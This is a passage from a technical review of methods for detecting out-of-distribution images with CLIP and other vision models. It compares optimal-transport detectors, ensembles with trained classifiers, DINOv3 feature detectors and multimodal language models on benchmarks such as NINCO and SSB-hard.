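| 5,096 | 26.28% | 93.79% |
| Whole test set | 23.65% | 94.49% |

With batches of 128 images, OT-DETECTOR only matches MCM, which needs just one image at a time and no crops. MCM with crops does better than OT-DETECTOR with batches of 256. OT-DETECTOR has a lower average FPR95 than NegLabel only when the batch is the whole test set.

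Liu and colleagues explain that a larger batch gives a better picture of the true distribution. The constraints of the transport problem create a separate difficulty for small batches. With 1,000 class names, each name receives a mass of 0.001, but each image in a batch of 16 has a mass of 0.0625. An image must therefore spread its mass over at least 63 names, even if it clearly shows a jay. In a batch of 128, it must still spread its mass over at least eight. Every image can send all its mass to one name only if the batch has at least 1,000 images and the classes are evenly represented.

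The crops add computation because CLIP's image encoder has to process 256 of them as well as the original image. With only 64 crops, average FPR95 was still lower than with the original image alone (25.18% versus 29.54%).

OT-DETECTOR uses the unlabelled test images as a group, and MCM and NegLabel do not, so comparing it with them is unfair. It is fairer to compare it with ANTS and other methods that use the test stream, such as *TTL* (2026), which learns text for OOD classes from unlabelled test images.

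### The assumption that classes are equally common

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same transport problem to improve CLIP's classification, and it helps to explain what the class weights do. CLIP predicts some classes too often, which Shin and colleagues attribute to unbalanced training data. For example, two CLIP models gave biased predictions for Abyssinian and Persian cats on a pet dataset where all breeds were equally common. OTTER corrects such biases by requiring the share of predictions in each class to match an estimate of how common that class is.

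In one example, two images belong to two different classes. CLIP gives the first image scores of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two classes, and the second image scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so it assigns both to the second class. If each class must receive one image, the optimal assignment moves the first image to the first class, which is correct. Knowing the true class frequencies improved accuracy by 4.8% on average across a range of image datasets.

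Shin and colleagues prove that this method leaves CLIP's predictions unchanged if the required class frequencies match those of CLIP's own predictions, so all the improvement comes from the information about class frequencies. They also prove that the method gives the best possible predictions if the frequencies are right and the model's probabilities are accurate for its original data. When the frequencies are wrong, their bound on the error in the transport plan grows with the size of the mistake.

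OT-DETECTOR assumes that every class appears equally often. This is true of the ID images in ImageNet's test set, but not of pictures from a wildlife camera that mostly photographs deer. Suppose 60 of the camera's 100 pictures show deer and the list of class names has ten animals. The name "deer" can receive the mass of only ten pictures, so most of the mass from the deer pictures must go to other animals. Many ordinary pictures of deer would therefore get low scores.

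The gain on ImageNet may have two sources that the experiments do not separate. The class weights correct CLIP's bias toward certain class names, which could help even if OOD images arrived one at a time. They also penalise names that match many OOD images in the current batch, which works only if the batch contains enough such images.

An extension of OTTER suggests a way to test this. It learns a fixed weight for each class from a validation set and applies the weights to single images. A detector could learn its weights from unlabelled ID images in the same way. If this detector kept most of OT-DETECTOR's advantage, that advantage would come mainly from correcting CLIP's bias, and the detector would no longer need a batch.

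### Transport on near-OOD sets

Liu and colleagues did not test OT-DETECTOR on SSB-hard or NINCO. A related method, POT, has results on both sets, but it works with classifiers trained on labelled images. In *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2024) represent each class by the average vector of its training images. POT transports mass between these averages and a batch of 512 test images, weighting each class by its frequency in the training data. An image with a high transport cost is more likely to be OOD.

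Ke and colleagues point out that transport cost alone is not enough to detect hard, near-OOD images, because these lie close to the ID classes and so have a low transport cost. They add that having to move all the mass may make the problem worse when the batch contains few ID images, since OOD images must then be matched to the missing classes.

Their remedy is to create artificial outliers. If μ_c is the average vector of class c and M the average of the test batch, the outlier for that class is

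μ_c + ω(M − μ_c), with ω > 1

If the class average is at 0 on a line, the batch average is at 1 and ω is 1.5, the outlier is at 1.5. OOD images pull the batch average away from the ID classes, so the outlier should lie in the direction of the OOD images. POT subtracts an image's transport cost to the outliers from its cost to the class averages. POT can then recognise an image as OOD if it is close to a class but even closer to the outliers.

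With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, POT had an AUROC of 80.4% on SSB-hard and 87.5% on NINCO, compared with 76.3% and 87.3% for the best of the other methods. With a ResNet-50, POT led by about ten points on SSB-hard but trailed by five on NINCO. This difference may arise because OOD images make up about half of a random batch with SSB-hard but only about one in nine images with NINCO, so the batch average contains less information about them. Even with the transformer, POT's FPR95 averaged 60.2% across the two sets.

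POT's ablation also suggests that the choice of vectors matters. When Ke and colleagues applied transport to the classifier's output scores instead of its internal features, near-OOD AUROC fell from 84.0% to 80.5% and FPR95 rose to 68.0%. OT-DETECTOR resembles the weaker version in that it represents an image only by its similarities to the classes.

Other methods use the term "optimal transport" for different procedures. *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function* (2025) proposes a score called OTOD, which combines a trained classifier's features, outputs and probabilities, and tests it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Lu, Guo and colleagues, in *A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint*, use transport while fine-tuning CLIP on up to 16 labelled images per class. Their transport plan connects the coordinates of an image vector with those of a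 text vector, so it does not compare sets of images and labels. The final detection score comes from an earlier method with added words. The hard tests are again ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20.

A transport problem could include information that OT-DETECTOR's costs lack. *From Inference to Adaptation* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds the distances between images and the distances between class names. A plan that sends two images to two names has an extra cost if the images are much closer together or farther apart than the names are. Yu and colleagues found that corruption changes similarities between images less than it changes similarities between images and text, and their method improved on the best previous ones by up to 3%. *GeoTTER*, a successor to OTTER, likewise encourages neighbouring images to receive the same label.

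Both methods address classification, where every image belongs to a listed class. In OOD detection, distances between images might reveal that the photographs matching "jay" form two groups, even if both groups have the same similarities to the class names, but they would not reveal which group shows jays. Yu and colleagues also give every class name the same weight, so if a batch contained too many jays, their method would still have to assign some of them to other classes.

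## Whether labelled images or larger models remove the difficulty

Optimal transport redistributes the similarities between images and class names, but it cannot add details that the names leave out. Labelled photographs of the ID classes might add them, but the detector would then no longer be zero-shot. A larger model might also help if it represents dalmatians and Great Pyrenees more distinctly.

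### Combining text matching with trained classifiers

In July 2025, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared three classifiers that differ in how much they learn from labelled ID images. A standard classifier learns all its weights from them, sometimes starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. A linear probe keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and trains a single layer on top of its image vectors. Zero-shot CLIP uses only the class names.

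Their method, COOkeD, averages the class probabilities of the three classifiers and measures how spread out the result is. If p₁ to p_K are the averaged probabilities, the score is the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

which is near zero when one class has almost all the probability. High entropy marks an image as OOD.

The order of averaging and taking the highest probability matters. Suppose the list contains jay, toucan and tractor. Two of three classifiers give a magpie a 90% probability of being a jay, the third gives it a 90% probability of being a toucan, and each divides the remaining 10% equally. The average of their top probabilities is still 90%. Averaging class by class first gives 62% for jay and 33% for toucan, so the disagreement lowers the top probability. Averaging the top probabilities did worst in the experiments.

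The table shows near-OOD AUROC for each classifier alone and for the average. Here the standard classifier is a ResNet-18, the CLIP model is CLIP-B/16, and the score is the highest class probability instead of the entropy.

| ID images | Near-OOD images | Standard classifier | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet, satellite images | held-out classes | 94.9% | 96.3% | 72.5% | 94.3% |
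| Textures | held-out classes | 71.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 77.7% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet with altered images | NINCO | 63.9% | 60.4% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.2% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy training labels | CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 78.0% |

On satellite images and textures, the linear probe alone beats the average of the three classifiers, so including zero-shot CLIP makes the result worse. On ImageNet, the three are about equally good, and their average is 4.5 points better than the best of them, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

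Training on labelled images also introduces weaknesses that text matching does not have. When about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong, the standard classifier lost 11.6 points, while zero-shot CLIP lost none because it never uses the labels. Zero-shot CLIP was also the best single classifier when the ID test images included corrupted photographs and drawings.

With a ResNet-50 and the entropy score, the full COOkeD ensemble did much better than zero-shot detectors on the unfamiliar kinds of image. It reached an AUROC of 79.4% on the held-out texture classes and 92.5% on satellite images, compared with 61.8% and 71.9% for MCM, which did better than NegLabel on both. Leaving out the linear probe lowered COOkeD's AUROC by about seven points on each.

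### Why unfamiliar images hurt text matching

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use the term "zero-shot shift" for ID images that differ from the image-text pairs CLIP learned from. The linear probe uses the same image vectors as zero-shot CLIP, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the two methods classify those vectors. On the 19 satellite classes, zero-shot CLIP classified 70.1% of the images correctly and the probe 99.6%. On the 23 texture classes, the figures were 55.8% and 83.7%. On ImageNet, the gap was much smaller (67.0% and 74.6%).

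CLIP's image vectors therefore separate the satellite classes almost perfectly, but the vectors for the class names are in the wrong places. This is probably because internet captions rarely state the land use in an aerial photograph or describe a surface with words like "porous". Some of the probe's advantage may also come from learning a dataset's conventions, such as how its creators distinguished two similar textures.

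When many ID images match their own class name only weakly, the threshold has to be low enough to accept them, so images from unlisted classes of the same general kind also pass. The satellite images in Wilds-FS-X, where every method performed close to chance, may be a more extreme case.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that added words bring no benefit under zero-shot shift, but their results support this only for near-OOD images. With satellite images as ID, NegLabel had a far-OOD AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 86.8% for MCM. With textures, the figures were 90.7% and 86.9%. Distant words evidently can help separate a satellite image from a handwritten digit, even when CLIP cannot classify the type of land.

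A probe gives up one advantage of text matching, because adding a class means collecting photographs of it and training the layer again.

### SCALE and trained classifiers on ImageNet

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a conventional classifier that doesn't use CLIP can beat zero-shot detectors. The SCALE method multiplies such a classifier's last internal features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones, and then calculates the Energy score. On the OpenOOD leaderboard, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use for comparison, a ResNet-50 with SCALE has an AUROC of 81.4% on the two near-OOD sets. NegLabel with CLIP-B/16 has 73.2% on the same sets.

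Most of this 8.2-point lead comes from the SCALE score. With MSP, which uses only the classifier's confidence, the same ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 76.0%, less than three points above NegLabel. COOkeD with CLIP-B/16 reaches 76.3%, so adding CLIP and a probe to the ResNet-50 helps less than switching to SCALE. COOkeD matches SCALE, at 81.7%, only with the larger CLIP-L/14.

SCALE may succeed partly because it detects changes in appearance. A related score, ASH, also beats MSP on the near-OOD sets, by about two points. But Yang and colleagues found that the variant ASH-B had no advantage on ImageNet-OOD, whose images look like ImageNet's own. Testing SCALE on ImageNet-OOD would show whether it keeps its advantage there.

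The leaderboard lists an even higher near-OOD AUROC of 95.2% for the method CombOOD. This result is hard to interpret because CombOOD's far-OOD AUROC is lower, at 90.2%, while every other method in the ImageNet comparison scores higher on far-OOD than on near-OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left CombOOD out of their additional tests because of problems with its implementation.

Lee and colleagues concluded that vision-language detectors are better than image-only ones, but they compared them on the four usual OOD sets, and the conclusion does not hold for near-OOD images on ImageNet. However, SCALE needs a classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs, and it still ranks an OOD image above an ID image in nearly one in five pairs.

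### Detecting new classes from image features alone

A detector can also work without text or labels. DINOv3 is a family of image encoders trained on images without captions or class labels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted two detectors to DINOv3's vectors for unlabelled ID images.

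The simpler detector is a Mahalanobis distance measured from the average of all ID images instead of from each class average:

distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the vector of the test image, μ is the average ID vector and Σ describes how the ID vectors vary. Differences count for more in directions where ID images vary little. A Great Pyrenees could therefore be far from the ID images if it differs from them in a feature that they all share. The distance fails if an unknown class lies in the middle of the known ones. With two ID classes at −1 and +1 on a line, an unknown class at 0 has the smallest distance of all.

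The other detector, ReSCOPED, examines the surroundings of each vector. It trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from ID vectors, and uses it to estimate the score s(z), the direction in which the density of ID vectors rises fastest. It then calculates

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ measures how sharply the density curves around z. For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) is −z and κ is d. Most points have a squared length close to d, so T is close to 1. At the exact centre T is 0, so ReSCOPED can recognise a point as unusual even where the density is highest. In practice, it learns the usual values of T from ID images and flags images whose values are rare.

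The table gives AUROC with 200 ImageNet classes as ID.

| DINOv3 model | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-S) | 71.4% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 61.2% |
| Base (ViT-B) | 79.5% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Large (ViT-L) | 86.5% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 91.0% |

The choice of detector matters less as the encoder grows. The average difference between the two detectors falls from 9.3 points with the small encoder to 0.5 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder determines the result more than the detector does.

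These figures cannot be compared with results for the longer and harder list of 1,000 classes. With 200 classes and CLIP-L/14, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an average near-OOD AUROC of 87.2% for MCM and 88.8% for NegLabel. The large DINOv3 model averages 88.7% with the Mahalanobis distance. The base-size model averages 79.7%, below both MCM (84.6%) and NegLabel (86.1%) with CLIP-B/16. The experiments differ in other ways, but they give no reason to think that image features alone solve the problem.

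As with ClusterMine, what counts as ID depends on the photographs, not the user's list, so the detector may flag a drawing of a dalmatian as OOD. Barkley and colleagues did not test altered images of the ID classes on ImageNet.

DINOv3 has a clearer advantage when known and unknown objects differ very little. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests whether a system can tell that a photographed statue is not in its reference collection when the statues are nearly identical. The system compares photographs with other photographs, so poor class names cannot cause its errors. AUROC was 80.6% with CLIP, 89.6% with DINOv2 and 92.6% with DINOv3. At a threshold that accepted 90% of known statues, CLIP accepted 67.4% of the unknown ones and DINOv3 accepted 21.6%.

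This qualifies the finding that the correct OOD names remove most of NegLabel's errors on NINCO. CLIP's image vectors may contain enough detail to separate two species but too little to separate two similar statues. The statue test is also another example of the difference between level and sharpness. Using the margin between the two best-matching statues instead of the highest similarity cut the share of unknown statues that DINOv3 accepted from about one in five to one in thirteen.

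### Larger versions of CLIP

A CLIP model's name gives the size of its image encoder and of the square patches the encoder divides an image into. CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-B/16 both have base-size encoders, but CLIP-B/16 uses smaller patches and so captures finer detail. CLIP-L/14 has a larger encoder and slightly smaller patches than CLIP-B/16. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured near-OOD AUROC with all three models.

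| ID images | Method | CLIP-B/32 | CLIP-B/16 | CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MCM | 68.1% | 68.9% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | NegLabel | 70.7% | 73.2% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | MCM | 83.3% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | NegLabel | 83.5% | 86.1% | 88.8% |
| Satellite images | MCM | 66.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| Satellite images | NegLabel | 57.8% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
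| Textures | MCM | 63.2% | 61.8% | 65.9% |
| Textures | NegLabel | 52.1% | 55.0% | 63.7% |

Moving from the smallest model to the largest raises MCM's score on the full ImageNet list by 5.2 points and NegLabel's by 7.2. These gains remove about a sixth of MCM's ranking errors and a quarter of NegLabel's. Most of the improvement comes with the larger network, since smaller patches alone add only 0.8 points for MCM and 2.5 for NegLabel.

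The length of the class list matters more than the size of the model. MCM does ten points better with CLIP-B/32 and 200 classes than with CLIP-L/14 and 1,000 classes. On textures, labelled images also help more than a larger model does. COOkeD with the smallest CLIP model has an AUROC of 78.6%, nearly 13 points above MCM with the largest.

A detector can improve on average and still make more of the most serious errors. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied unknown images that a classifier accepts with high confidence because they are close to a known class. They report that stronger encoders can increase this risk. One possible reason is that an encoder that groups jays more tightly also draws magpies into the group. AUROC can rise even while a few magpies get higher scores than before, because it depends on the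 ranking of all the images.

Chen and colleagues therefore check whether an image has enough evidence for its predicted class, instead of applying one threshold to every class. Their method reduced confident false acceptances on birds, aircraft and a hard ImageNet test while rejecting the same share of known images.

### Recognition of unusual concepts

Newer models could help in a different way, by recognising more of the things a class list leaves out. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OODConceptBench, which tests 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts in seven categories, including fictional things, fine-grained textures, unusual viewpoints and objects with misleading text on them.

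The benchmark pairs each image with one concept and counts the image as recognised if its similarity to the concept's name exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold for each model, Luo and colleagues measured the highest similarity of each of 2,000 ordinary images, such as digits and pets, to any of the benchmark's concepts. They chose a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below. The table gives average recognition rates.

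| Release year | Number of models | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

The large rise after 2021 comes mostly from how Luo and colleagues chose the harder subset. They selected images whose similarity to their own concept was below 0.3031 in CLIP-B/32, then tested that same model with a threshold of 0.2949. The model could therefore recognise only images with similarities between those two values, and it recognised 15.0%. Three of the five models from 2021 are versions of CLIP-B/32. The other two, both versions of CLIP-B/16, recognised 36% and 37%.

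The fall in 2023 has a similar explanation, as that group includes two models trained on much less data, which recognised 0.5% and 10.6% of the harder subset. Without them, the average for 2023 is 46.2%, close to that for 2022. The groups for 2024 and 2025 each contain a single family of models, and all four models from 2025 are base-size. EVA02-L/14, a large model from 2023, had the best result, 59.6%. The base-size model in the same family recognised 50.0%, so size seems to matter within a family.

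Some apparent failures may also be labelling errors. Luo and colleagues collected many of the images through web searches, and their manual review removed unusable files but did not check whether each image showed its concept. An image that does not show its concept should have a low similarity to the concept's name, so selecting for low similarity would concentrate such images in the harder subset. Web images make up 48% of the full set and 62% of the harder subset, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

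Recognition is also different from detection, since a model that recognises magpies can still accept one as a jay if it isn't given the word "magpie". Luo and colleagues found that, with pet breeds as the ID classes, a conventional detection test had nearly the same AUROC on the full set (83.0%) as on the harder subset (83.1%), although recognition rates on the two differed widely.

The results matter more for methods that add words, because a correct negative label helps only if the model connects it with the image. On the full set, recognition of fine-grained concepts and textures rose only from 56.4% for 2021 models to 59.5% for 2025 models.

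### What OODBench measures

*OODBench*, published in February 2026, asks multimodal models whether an image contains a certain object, and then whether the image does not contain it. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The hard examples are objects that both CLIP and BLIP-2 fail to match properly with their names, often because the object is inconspicuous or has an unusual form.

GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the questions correctly on ordinary examples and 65.1% on hard ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. GPT-4o's recall, the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" to which it said "yes", fell from 95.7% to 71.0%. Its recall and published precision imply that it also said "yes" to about 41% of the hard questions for which "no" was correct. Trouble with the negative wording cannot explain the whole drop, because the ordinary examples use the same wording.

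A separate set of questions tests recognition, counting and comparison in images with at least two kinds of object. GPT-4o counted correctly on 48.3% of ordinary examples and 36.0% of hard ones, so most of its counting errors have nothing to do with the examples being unusual. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard yes-or-no questions to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary ones to 78.1%.

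The hard examples do not depend much on which models select them. When the researchers replaced both CLIP and BLIP-2 on one of the source datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about two points.

OODBench calls these examples OOD, but a small or oddly shaped car is still ID if "car" is on the list. The benchmark therefore tests covariate shift and inconspicuous objects, and its accuracy figures don't show how often GPT-4o would accept a Great Pyrenees as a dalmatian.

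### Multimodal models as detectors

ANTS and MM-OOD (the method in *Vision Also You Need*) use multimodal models to write labels for the unknown images. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, instead use such models to classify the images directly. They gave each model an image, the names of 200 ImageNet classes and the option "none of these classes", and asked for a confidence value for every option. They then applied a softmax to these values and used the highest result for any ID class as the detection score.

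| Model | NINCO, AUROC | NINCO, FPR95 | SSB-hard, AUROC | SSB-hard, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-B/32 | 85.3% | 62.3% | 78.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 22.3% | 81.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.0% | 21.6% | 77.4% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 52.9% | 58.1% | 78.4% |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.3% | 100% | 62.4% | 100% |

GPT-4o had a much lower FPR95 than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but its AUROC on SSB-hard was only three points higher. The two measures diverge partly because multimodal models tend to give confidence values near 0 or 100. If a detector gives only two scores and accepts a share a of ID images and a share b of OOD images, then

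AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

A detector that accepts 97% of ID images and 35% of OOD images has an AUROC of 81% and an FPR95 of 35%. If it accepts only 92% of ID images and 1% of OOD images, its AUROC is 95.5%, but its FPR95 is 100%. To accept 95% of ID images, its threshold must drop to the lower of its two scores, so it accepts every image. This could explain why InternVL2-76B has an AUROC of 95.6% and an FPR95 of 100% on iNaturalist.

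The comparison has other limits. Kim and colleagues used a quarter of the benchmark and excluded replies in the wrong format, which made up 15% of GPT-4o's replies and 20% of Claude's. For most of the commercial models, the most common fault was failing to identify the image, so this may have removed many of the hardest cases. GPT-4o still did better than OpenCLIP when both were tested only on the images for which GPT-4o gave a valid reply. But OpenCLIP-B/32 is a small model, and GPT-4o's average AUROC over the two sets, 86.7%, is slightly below the 88.8% that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report for NegLabel with CLIP-L/14 on the full sets.

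Kim and colleagues then had the model first suggest 20 class names similar to the image and 20 dissimilar ones, which were added as options to the 200 ID classes. In one example, the model had called a doughnut a bagel, but with the added options it chose "chocolate dipped donut". On a smaller sample of 5% of the benchmark, this step raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 82.3% to 92.6% on SSB-hard and from 94.0% to 96.8% on NINCO.

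However, FPR95 on NINCO rose from 14.8% to 18.7%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ID images with inaccurate or incomplete labels, for which the model suggested a better name than the official one. When the threshold had to accept only 90% of ID images, the extra options reduced the error on NINCO from 8.6% to 0.5%. The share of valid replies fell from 88% to 80%.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and similar results on SSB-hard or NINCO are hard to find for models released in 2025 and 2026. Some newer tests don't give models the option to reject an image. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but its closed-world prompts allow only classes from the list as answers, so those results can't show whether the models would reject an image from an unknown class.

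The nearest evidence for a later model comes from a different task. *Seeing Across Views* (2025) asks multiple-choice questions about the positions of objects in scenes with robots. When the researchers changed the questions so that "none of the above" was correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. This shows that a model may choose a wrong option even when it can answer "none of the above". Spatial questions are harder for these models than naming an animal, so the figure does not predict how often GPT-5 would call a magpie a jay.
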